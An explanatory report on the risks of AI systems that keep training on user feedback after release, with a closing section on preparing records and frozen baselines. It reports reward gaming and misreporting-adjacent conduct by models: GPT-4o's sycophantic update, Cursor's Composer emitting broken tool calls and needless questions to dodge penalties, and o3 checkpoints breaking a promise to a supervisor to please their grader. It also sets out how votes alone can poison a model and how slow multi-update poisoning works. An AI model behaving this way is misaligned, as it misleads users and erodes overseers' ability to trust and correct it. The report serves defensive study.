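# Monitoring AI systems that keep learning after release, for rare harms and manipulated feedback

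## Systems that keep learning from their users after release

A continually learning system is an AI system that its developer keeps training after release on data from its users. The best-known AI systems today are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or commands to other software by passing the user's words through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Usually the developer then stops training, tests the model, and releases the version that passed. In a continually learning system, users' ratings, accepted edits, corrections and complaints (together, feedback) become new training data. Training on this data changes the weights, and a new version replaces the old one every few weeks, or in some cases every few hours.

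Developers have good reasons to want a system that keeps learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on a customer's files however often the customer corrects it. Continued learning can fix these problems, but it also means that people soon use a different model from the one that passed the safety tests. Some of the harms that updates can introduce are too rare to notice by reading a few hundred conversations. And because the system learns from its users, they can teach it bad behavior, by accident or on purpose.

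### Three ways to run a model after release

The simplest design is to freeze the model's weights at release, so that conversations with users do not change it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes such a model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from the work it does. A company or government institute that tests a frozen model can be sure that the public will use the same model.

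Most large developers retrain their models occasionally. They collect feedback for weeks or months, train a successor away from users, test it, and release it under a new name or number. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain put the usual gap between such releases at a few months in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The successor is also frozen, so its test results hold until the next release, when testing starts over.

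In the third design, the model keeps training while people use it. The Oxford post describes CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so there is never a finished model. Real developers instead gather feedback for a while, compute one update and save the new weights as a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is as fixed as any frozen model, so developers can test it, release it and later go back to it. More frequent updates leave less time to test each checkpoint, so the difference between occasional retraining and continual learning is a matter of degree.

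### Memory and retrieval leave the weights alone

A chatbot can greet a returning user by name without having learned anything in this sense, because other software has looked up a stored note and placed it in the model's context, the text that the model processes before answering. Document retrieval works the same way. The context can also include feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model may well improve its answer when a user's complaint is in its context, but that the improvement disappears once the complaint is gone.

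The difference between learning stored in memory and learning stored in weights matters most when an operator has to undo a harmful change. The operator can find a harmful entry in a memory store and delete it. Nobody can identify a harmful habit by reading the weights in the same way, or reliably remove it without affecting the rest of the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares the attempt to brain surgery. The operator can return to an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

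### Cursor's update loop

One of the most detailed public accounts of rapid updating comes from Cursor, a code editor with AI models of its own. Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and users accepted or rejected what it showed them. Cursor's engineers turned those choices into a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

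0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and by showing nothing when it is below. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In October 2025 RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) called this the first successful use of the technique in a production service.

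Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. It needed to move quickly because of its training method, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that brought a high reward. The calculation Cursor used is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model. After each update, the existing data come from the previous version, and Cursor can get fresh data only by releasing the new checkpoint to users. Release is therefore a step within training, and a cautious developer who wanted to finish training before release would need a different method.

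In March 2026, by Daily Dose of Data Science's dating, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, go through one cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, across billions of tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text).
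2. Cursor's data pipeline distils those responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the change.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, among them Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch any significant decline.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and collection starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. If it ran continuously, it would produce four or five checkpoints a day, or about 1,750 a year.

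Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. Even if they are exact, they are averages, which barely change when a rare harm becomes more common. A fault that affects 15 conversations in a million instead of 10 raises the overall failure rate by 0.0005 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward faults, in which Composer learned a bad habit because of how the reward was calculated.

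The users whose data trains the system also don't represent all users. Cursor's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, rules out training on users' inputs except in a few cases, such as explicit consent. More than half of all users had privacy mode switched on, according to a Cursor security page quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, so Composer probably learned from fewer than half of its users.

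### The loop after SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, exercised an option to buy Cursor on June 16, 2026 and closed the deal on August 14, tbreak reported. Cursor confirmed the purchase in its own announcement. By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's publications leave it unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Its *Composer* page carries the new name and still lists the post about the loop, but most of the page's text seems to date from the spring. The company's release notes describe other kinds of training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes simulated programming tasks, 25 times as many as for the previous model. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, mentions trillions of tokens of Cursor data that capture how users work with code and software tools.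 This is also learning from users, but it happens in bulk before a numbered release. *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes a series of training stages followed by a single release. None of the three mentions live updating. This is only weak evidence that the loop stopped, because Cursor also said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size, and a loop could be updating those. The joint Grok models appear to be retrained occasionally.

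Other developers have said less. Greylock's *RL in Real Life*, an investor's blog post, names Cognition, another AI coding company, alongside Cursor as an early adopter of live tuning from accepted suggestions. Microsoft now sells some of the tools for this kind of learning. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that its Foundry platform lets a customer's experts rate the work of AI agents, feeds the ratings into an improvement loop, and can apply reinforcement learning to supported models with the customer's own data. Dotson does not report how often the weights change. In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.20. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* took this as a sign of continuous learning, but that is a guess, because quick rounds of ordinary retraining would look the same from outside. In November,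 Grok 4.8 was going through the usual sequence, with reinforcement learning after the initial training and a limited rollout to follow, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported.

Part of the explanation may be that most feedback is hard to use. Tab's users either press a key or don't, but people talking to a general assistant mostly just reply, and a program has to work out from the reply whether the last answer was any good. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that effective methods for this were lacking, and proposes one. The method compares the model's original answer with the answer it would have given had it already seen the user's next message, then trains the model on the difference. On real conversations, this improved how well a model followed instructions without damaging its other abilities.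 Research is also moving toward models that change themselves. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusted its own weights and, in the test, repaired a broken version of itself. Writing in November 2026, Downes still describes the normal model as one that developers train and then freeze.

### Why a release test expires

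A test before release covers only one checkpoint. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's description of the problem, an institute tests model M and reports on it, but the weights keep changing, so users interact with M′, then M″, and so on. The report can go out of date without anyone attacking the system. Suppose CodeBot refuses a risky request and the user objects that they are a security professional. Many users who say this are telling the truth. Training that rewards satisfied users will then teach CodeBot to refuse less often, and the refusal rate in the report will no longer be accurate. CodeBot could also learn how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a developer can't count on an update to leave it unchanged.

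These are thought experiments, and the Oxford post doesn't measure how quickly a test becomes outdated. It also imagines a model that changes with every interaction, which makes the problem look worse than it is in a loop like Cursor's, where every checkpoint is tested before users get it. But tests must be quick to fit into a five-hour cycle, and they can miss a gradual decline if they compare each update only with the version before. Cursor's check, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, guards against an update that is worse than the previous version. Dotson writes that in Microsoft's product, each improvement becomes the next baseline. If a model lost 0.1% of its correct refusals with every update, too little for any test to flag, it would lose almost 10% of them after 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace, without any of these comparisons showing a problem. To detect such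 a decline, the developer has to compare the current checkpoint with a reference model, a frozen, tested checkpoint kept for that purpose.

The Oxford post also raises a problem with testing more often. If the test conversations end up in the training data, the model may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. The developer can keep them out if it runs the tests and knows which conversations they are.

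According to the Oxford post of January 2026, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and was still "pretty far by AI timelines". Eleven months later that still looks about right, going by what the makers of these models announce. But at least one narrower product, Tab, had been learning from its users in this way since autumn 2025.

### Drift: when users or right answers change

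The Oxford post uses "drift" to mean that the model itself has moved away from what the testers saw. Statisticians use it to mean a change in the world that the model serves. The two are worth keeping apart because a monitor can easily mistake one for the other. If x is what a user asks and y is the right answer, drift in the statisticians' sense has two basic forms.

Inputs change when P(x), the frequency of each kind of request, changes. For example, more people ask about antibiotics in winter, so the model has to give some answers far more often, but the right answers are the same as in summer. The right answer changes when P(y|x), the probability that y is right given the request x, changes. For example, if a regulator withdraws a drug over a dangerous side effect, "keep taking it until your appointment" becomes bad advice overnight, even though users phrase the question exactly as they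 did the day before.

Neither form of drift involves intent to mislead the system. Feedback that people give in order to change what the system learns is feedback manipulation, even if drift is also occurring. Drift causes problems for frozen models too, but in a system that keeps learning it also enters the training data, so a change in the users can change the model by the next update.

### An invented assistant, and what makes a harm rare

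In an invented example, an AI assistant answers questions from the general public in 1,000,000 conversations a day. It receives 20,000 user ratings a day, and its developer retrains it daily on those ratings. The harm to watch for is advice to stop a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor. The baseline rate of this harm is 10 conversations per million. After a run of updates, the rate rises to 15 per million.

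The count alone does not reveal what happened. Over all kinds of request x, the rate of the harm is

rate = Σ P(x) · h(x),

where h(x) is the chance that the current checkpoint gives the harmful advice in reply to x. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 conversations in each million are about stopping a medicine, and that the invented assistant gives the harmful advice in 1% of them. That makes 10. If a news story raises the number of such conversations to 1,500 and the model stays as it was, the count goes to 15. If the number stays at 1,000 and the model now goes wrong in 1.5% of them, the count also goes to 15. The users changed in the first case and the model in the second, and the developer would need to respond quite differently.

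At baseline, this harm occurs in only 0.001% of conversations, but it still affects many people. At a million conversations a day, the baseline rate produces 10 cases daily, or 3,650 a year, and the higher rate produces 5,475 a year. Yet a reviewer who read 10,000 random conversations would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one case at the baseline rate, and about 14% at the higher rate. A test aimed at questions about medicines would be much more likely to find one, if someone had thought to write it.

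The ratings are little help. Even if each one belongs to a different conversation, they cover only 2% of conversations, so at the baseline rate a harmful conversation gets a rating about once every five days. A user who was hoping to hear that they could stop taking the tablets may well give that conversation a good rating.

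## How feedback goes wrong, by accident and by design

Feedback can make a model worse even when every user is honest, if the reward doesn't match what users need (a reward fault). Users can also make a model worse on purpose (feedback manipulation). Reward faults are much better documented, mainly because OpenAI and Cursor have described their own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

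OpenAI retrained GPT-4o occasionally, with five major updates in about a year, while Cursor's models learned continually. But both learned from the same kind of feedback, and GPT-4o's reward went wrong in a way that could happen in any feedback loop.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

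Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w)Q + wT,

where Q is the main signal, T is the signal from the thumbs and w is the weight on the thumbs. A frank answer scores Q = 0.8 and T = 0.5. A flattering one scores Q = 0.6 and T = 0.9. The flattering answer's advantage is then −0.2(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.6w − 0.2, so the frank answer wins as long as w is below one third, and above that the flattering answer wins. Nobody has lied about what they like, and the main signal still prefers the frank answer. It just no longer decides the outcome.

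Before release, OpenAI's new model did well on the standard test sets, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch. They said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the model.

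The A/B test was less independent than it looks because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A developer who trains on a signal and then measures success with the same signal can't learn from the test that the signal is wrong.

Staff watched the new version for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday, April 27 they could see something was wrong. Late that night they limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was quick, but sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, where anyone could see it. Staff would not notice within a weekend that a harm had risen from 10 to 15 conversations in a million.

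OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to test for sycophancy. It also said it would announce subtle updates, which it had not done with this one. Giving testers more weight seems right, since only they noticed the problem. But their review is also the slowest check, and a developer who releases several checkpoints a day can't have experts spend days on each one.

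OpenAI published its explanation four days after the rollback began and called it an early assessment. It did not report an experiment in which removing only the thumbs signal eliminated the sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Hearts and thank-yous

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides cleaner evidence of what happens when a developer gives more weight to users' approval. In a production experiment, researchers trained a chat model to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. They compared a baseline with a moderate and an aggressive version, each of which answered at least a million prompts from real users. The more weight the hearts had in training, the more hearts the model received. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the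 aggressive version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people like to answer a warm goodbye with a heart.

Much of what people write to an assistant is courtesy rather than a judgment of the answer, and a system that learns from replies can mistake that courtesy for success. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with two small models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. In each run, a personal assistant did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A second, frozen model read the user's reactions and picked out the attempts that seemed to have succeeded, and each night the assistant trained on those. Kongsilp did 127 runs, some simulating a year of use.

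One version of the frozen reader misclassified replies as approval when users gave up and thanked the assistant for trying. Three of the five assistants trained with it collapsed after learning from such replies on the first night. Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with this reader performed nearly as well as assistants trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week runs in a shopping simulation, the larger the share of failed attempts among an assistant's lessons, the worse it tended to perform at the end (a rank correlation of −0.81).

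The most important result for medical advice came from a customer service simulation in which customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Interpreting reactions better can't fix this, because the customers didn't know the assistant had failed. Someone who stops a blood pressure medicine on an assistant's advice may feel well that evening and leave a thumbs-up, and if harm follows, it comes weeks later, outside the conversation. Kongsilp's models were tiny and the users were simulated, so we can infer little from the rate of collapse about a large commercial assistant, but a larger model also can't get information from users that they don't have.

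### Cursor's two reward faults

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward faults of a different kind in Cursor's five-hour loop. Both let the model take an action without penalty.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and sometimes it writes a call so badly formed that it can't run. Cursor at first threw these examples away, which looks like sensible cleaning of a dataset. It also meant that a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure costs 1 and a discarded example counts as 0 (the values are invented). If the chance of success is p, a real attempt earns on average

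p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is below zero whenever p is less than 50%. On hard tasks a broken call therefore beats an attempt, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping those examples and counting them as bad. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it.

The other fault came from the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits to a user's code. Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This is harder to recognize as a fault, because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, and any single conversation might look fine. But the reward didn't penalize unnecessary questions, so the rate of edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate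 stabilized.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing nothing, but in that case Cursor wanted the behavior. A score of 0 for an action is a fault only if the developer didn't want that action, so no automatic check of the reward formula would have found the problem.

Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic that real users will expose cheating. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will report each trick as a bug. That is plausible for code, because users eventually find out whether it runs. It is much less plausible for faults that users enjoy, as many did with GPT-4o, or can't see, as with Kongsilp's customers. Medical advice can have both kinds of fault.

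### Training a model to please its grader

Composer learned two particular tricks, but training could also teach a model a more general habit of working out what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards and doing that, whatever its developers or users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

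It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model is pleasing its grader or doing what its developers intend, because the behavior is identical whenever the grader and the developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote two sets of fictitious documents in which they disagree. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second, the roles are reversed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set and gave both copies the same test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

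A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap attributable to the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), describes a late checkpoint that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

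This result comes from one training run with automated graders, and nobody has repeated the measurement on a product that learns from its users. But there are two reasons to worry about such products. First, the tendency grew with more reinforcement learning, and a continually learning system keeps getting more. Second, reward faults may strengthen the tendency. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. If a feedback loop leaves a fault like Composer's in place, the model might therefore learn more than that one trick. A model with this tendency could also behave best in conversations that look like an audit.

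### Spam filters and Tay

All of that can happen with honest users, but people have also been attacking learning systems deliberately for a long time. Spam filters were an early target because spammers make money by getting past them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes, a filter that learned from its users' mail, could make it useless.

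Attackers tried something similar on Gmail, a far larger system. Gmail users can mark a message as "not spam", and Google uses these reports to train its filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large malicious campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. He adds that the most advanced groups did this regularly, but he does not say whether any of the campaigns got more spam through. Bursztein also describes the reverse tactic of using feedback to get honest content punished. In 2017, for example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app.

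Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of feedback going wrong, but it is poor evidence about how easily feedback changes a model's weights. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting racist messages. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The case does show that strangers will spend time corrupting a chatbot for fun. But some of the posts only repeated what users had said, so they don't show that Tay had learned anything. eWeek reports that Tay later produced offensive posts of its own, which could be a result of learning.

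### What votes alone can do to a language model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The attacker in this study has an ordinary user account and can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't see the training data, change the weights or write the model's answers. Earlier attacks usually let the attacker supply the bad answer, but here the model has to produce the false statement itself before anyone can vote for it.

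Hillel and colleagues mixed such votes with ordinary feedback and used the mix to train two open models of about 7 billion weights, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B. The main results are for Zephyr. Most experiments used KTO, a training method that takes single answers labeled good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They also tried DPO, which takes pairs of answers with one marked as better. In most of the tests after training, the model had to choose between a true and a false answer.

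| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Share of poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about invented things, two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news, two choices | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73%, against 34% without poison |
| Insecure computer code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented things or false news, open-ended | up to 2,000 of 5,000 | no effect |
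| Open-ended, with much more poison | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| False claims with DPO, two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 11%, relative to the original model |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have noticed nothing.

A model choosing at random between two answers would score 50%, so the 51% result means that the attack destroyed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a preference for the lie. The 65% and 73% results show real preferences for the lie, though neither is overwhelming. When the model had to answer in its own words, which is how people use an assistant, the false facts didn't appear until half of the training data was poisoned. Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those of KTO, which seems generous given that DPO scored 11% with two choices and 5% in open answers.

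The insecure code result is more worrying, because the attack worked in open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does sometimes than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has learned. The harm in the invented example is of the easier kind, because the assistant already gives the bad advice in about 1% of conversations about stopping a medicine. An attacker would only have to make that mistake more common.

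### Why the number of bad ratings can matter more than their share

A large product can be vulnerable even when honest users vastly outnumber attackers. In the test with false news, 100 poisoned examples still worked among 10,000 clean ones, and Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same on a larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents meant to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger was a particular phrase and the behavior was producing gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on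 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned already trained models, which is closer to what happens in a feedback loop.

A rough calculation shows why clean data may fail to dilute poison. Training works through the data in small batches and adjusts the weights after each. Suppose there are n examples, of which k are poisoned, and B examples in a batch. One pass takes n/B steps. An average step contains kB/n poisoned examples, and each has a weight of 1/B in that step's adjustment. The total push from the poison is therefore proportional to

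(n/B) × (kB/n) × (1/B) = k/B,

and n has dropped out. More clean data means less poison per step but also more steps. Clean examples weaken the poison only if they push against it, and most of them are about something else entirely. A thumbs-up for a good pasta recipe does nothing to defend the truth about blood pressure tablets.

The same calculation suggests an exception when the developer computes a single adjustment from all the data at once. B then equals n, so the push is proportional to k/n and the share matters. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's live training needs large batches, so a loop like Cursor's may be harder to poison than these experiments imply, though nobody seems to have tested this.

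The invented assistant receives 20,000 ratings a day. If an attack's success depends on how many ratings the attacker submits, about 100 might be enough, as in the false news test. If it depends on the attacker's share of all ratings, matching the roughly 1% in that test would take 200. The difference doesn't matter much here, because a determined person with a few helpers could produce either number.

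An attack should probably be compared with the number of ratings on its subject rather than with the total of 20,000. In the example, about 1,000 conversations a day concern stopping a medicine, and if users rate 2% of them, as they do overall, the developer gets 20 honest ratings a day on the subject. An attacker who adds 20 more supplies half of the ratings the model learns from on that subject that day, but increases the total by only 0.1%. Rare subjects are easy to attack and rare harms are hard to find because so few people rate those conversations.

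Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, poisoned 3% to 5% of two preference datasets, trained 22 models on them and found that the damage rose log-linearly with the poisoned share. This is consistent with results that describe the effect in terms of counts, because in a dataset of fixed size a larger share is also a larger count, and the experiment can't separate the two. They also found that larger models were not reliably safer. When the attack tried to make models mention a chosen brand or political topic, the average success ranged from under 1 percentage point for one model to about 82 for another. Their attacker could rewrite the training answers, which a user with only a vote can't do.

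Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a model that always answers in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

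Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German goes with the task of listing numbers or with the name Michael, and training tends to settle on the task. The clean lists share the task but have no German, which leaves only the name. The effect needs a trigger and clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones, so most poison won't get stronger this way. But a day of honest feedback would contain plenty of similar examples. A developer who trains on a suspicious batch separately and sees nothing happen therefore can't conclude that it is harmless.

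### Scattered poison and coherent poison

Researchers who study data streams, where a program learns from examples as they arrive, worked on this problem before chatbots learned from votes. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two types of poisoning by whether the bad examples form a consistent pattern.

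In instance-based poisoning, the attacker sends separate corrupted examples, such as correct inputs with the wrong label. For the invented assistant, this could be scattered thumbs-down ratings on various answers that tell people to see a doctor. Outlier filters can catch some of these examples. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this kind of poisoning won't set off a false alarm for drift, but it can make the system adapt more slowly to a real change or overshoot.

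In concept-based poisoning, the bad examples form a consistent pattern that looks like a new fact about the world. Hundreds of accounts might approve of answers that tell people to stop taking one particular drug, all with the same plausible story about a newly discovered side effect. No single rating is an outlier, because the others match it. An attacker needs to know much more about the real data to do this well, but can also do more damage. The attack can trigger a false alarm for drift, so that the system adapts to a change that never happened, or it can cancel out a real change the system is trying to learn.

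Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish a real change from a coordinated attack, as Korycki and Krawczyk point out. These detectors measure how much new data differ from old data and raise a signal when the difference passes a threshold. If a regulator withdraws a drug, users' ratings of the old advice will shift suddenly and consistently, just as they would in an attack. Separating the two causes requires information from outside the feedback. Korycki and Krawczyk worked with classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A chatbot's feedback is messier, which probably makes real changes and attacks even harder to tell apart.

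### Poisoning spread over many updates

A system that trains once gives an attacker one chance. A system that trains every day can be pushed a little every day, with each push too small to stand out. How far this gets depends on how strongly honest feedback pulls back. Suppose d is how far the attacker has moved the model, in percentage points, and that each day the attack adds δ while honest feedback removes a fraction λ of the distance. Then

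d(tomorrow) = (1 − λ) × d(today) + δ,

and d levels off at δ/λ. If the attack adds 0.1 points a day and honest feedback removes 1% of the distance, the model ends up 10 points away, and gets halfway there in about 69 days. If honest feedback removes 20% a day, the attacker never gets beyond half a point. Souly and colleagues did find that a backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean data, so there is some pull, but nobody has published a value of λ for a commercial assistant. On a subject with 20 honest ratings a day it may well be small.

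In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) prove a similar result for learners that limit how far each update can move the weights from their previous values. They classify attacks by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned updates grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if their number stays below some fixed limit. It is bounded if the strength of each poisoned update grows more slowly than the number of updates. It is shifted if it moves the data in some direction on average, rather than adding noise that averages out.

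If an attack is infrequent, a defender can guarantee that the model still converges on the right answer, even when each corruption is enormous. Frequent, bounded noise is also manageable. But if the attack is frequent and shifted, sometimes no learner of this type can guarantee convergence, even when each corruption is bounded and the honest data never change, because the attack is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the task. Hu and Duan assume a very strong attacker, who knows the current model and its data. Their theorem is about what a defender can guarantee, and it does not show that an ordinary user with a few accounts would succeed.

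An attacker doesn't always need to wait, however. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker access to a single step in a sequence, with no knowledge of the model or of the other steps. The attacker degraded that step's training images, for example by blurring them. This did no harm to what the model learned from the other images when it trained on everything together, but when it learned step by step, it got worse both at what it had learned before and at what it learned afterward. An attacker with a negligible share of all the data a system will ever see may still be able to supply most of the data for one update. The models tested were small image classifiers that kept no old examples, and a developer who mixes older data into each update should be less exposed.

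There is less evidence for language models. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers continued the initial training of models with 3 and 7 billion weights, using text that contained false facts. The false beliefs also appeared, more weakly, in some other tasks and in other languages. If manipulated feedback has a similar effect, a developer who finds manipulated ratings in English should also check the model's answers in other languages, such as Spanish.

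### Attacks that nobody has reported

No developer of a large language model appears to have published anything like Bursztein's account of the campaigns against Gmail. The public doesn't know whether anyone has ever changed a commercial chatbot by manipulating its ratings, how many ratings come from coordinated accounts, how many of those the developers filter out, or how much weight the rest carry in training. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention manipulation. Hillel and colleagues, who told major providers about their attack, acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

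The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. A successful attack on a narrow subject would not change benchmark scores, and users who believed the false answers wouldn't complain. A developer who did notice the change in the model's answers might mistake it for drift or a fault in the reward.

Still, there is a decent argument that attacks have been rare so far. Spammers could see within hours whether their messages got through. Someone who manipulates the ratings of an occasionally retrained model has to wait months for the next release, and then can't tell whether the ratings affected it. Bursztein recommends making attackers wait and giving them as little information as possible about what worked, and occasional retraining happens to do both. If an assistant retrains every day, an attacker can ask the same question the next morning and see whether the answer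 has changed.

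## Setting up records, baselines and a frozen copy before release

If harmful medical advice in the invented example rises from 10 to 15 conversations per million, the developer will want to know when the rise began, which ratings the assistant had learned from by then, and whether the version that passed the safety tests would have given the same answers. Answering these questions requires data saved before anyone suspected a problem. A developer who has overwritten the old weights, or never recorded which accounts the ratings came from, can't recover that information later.

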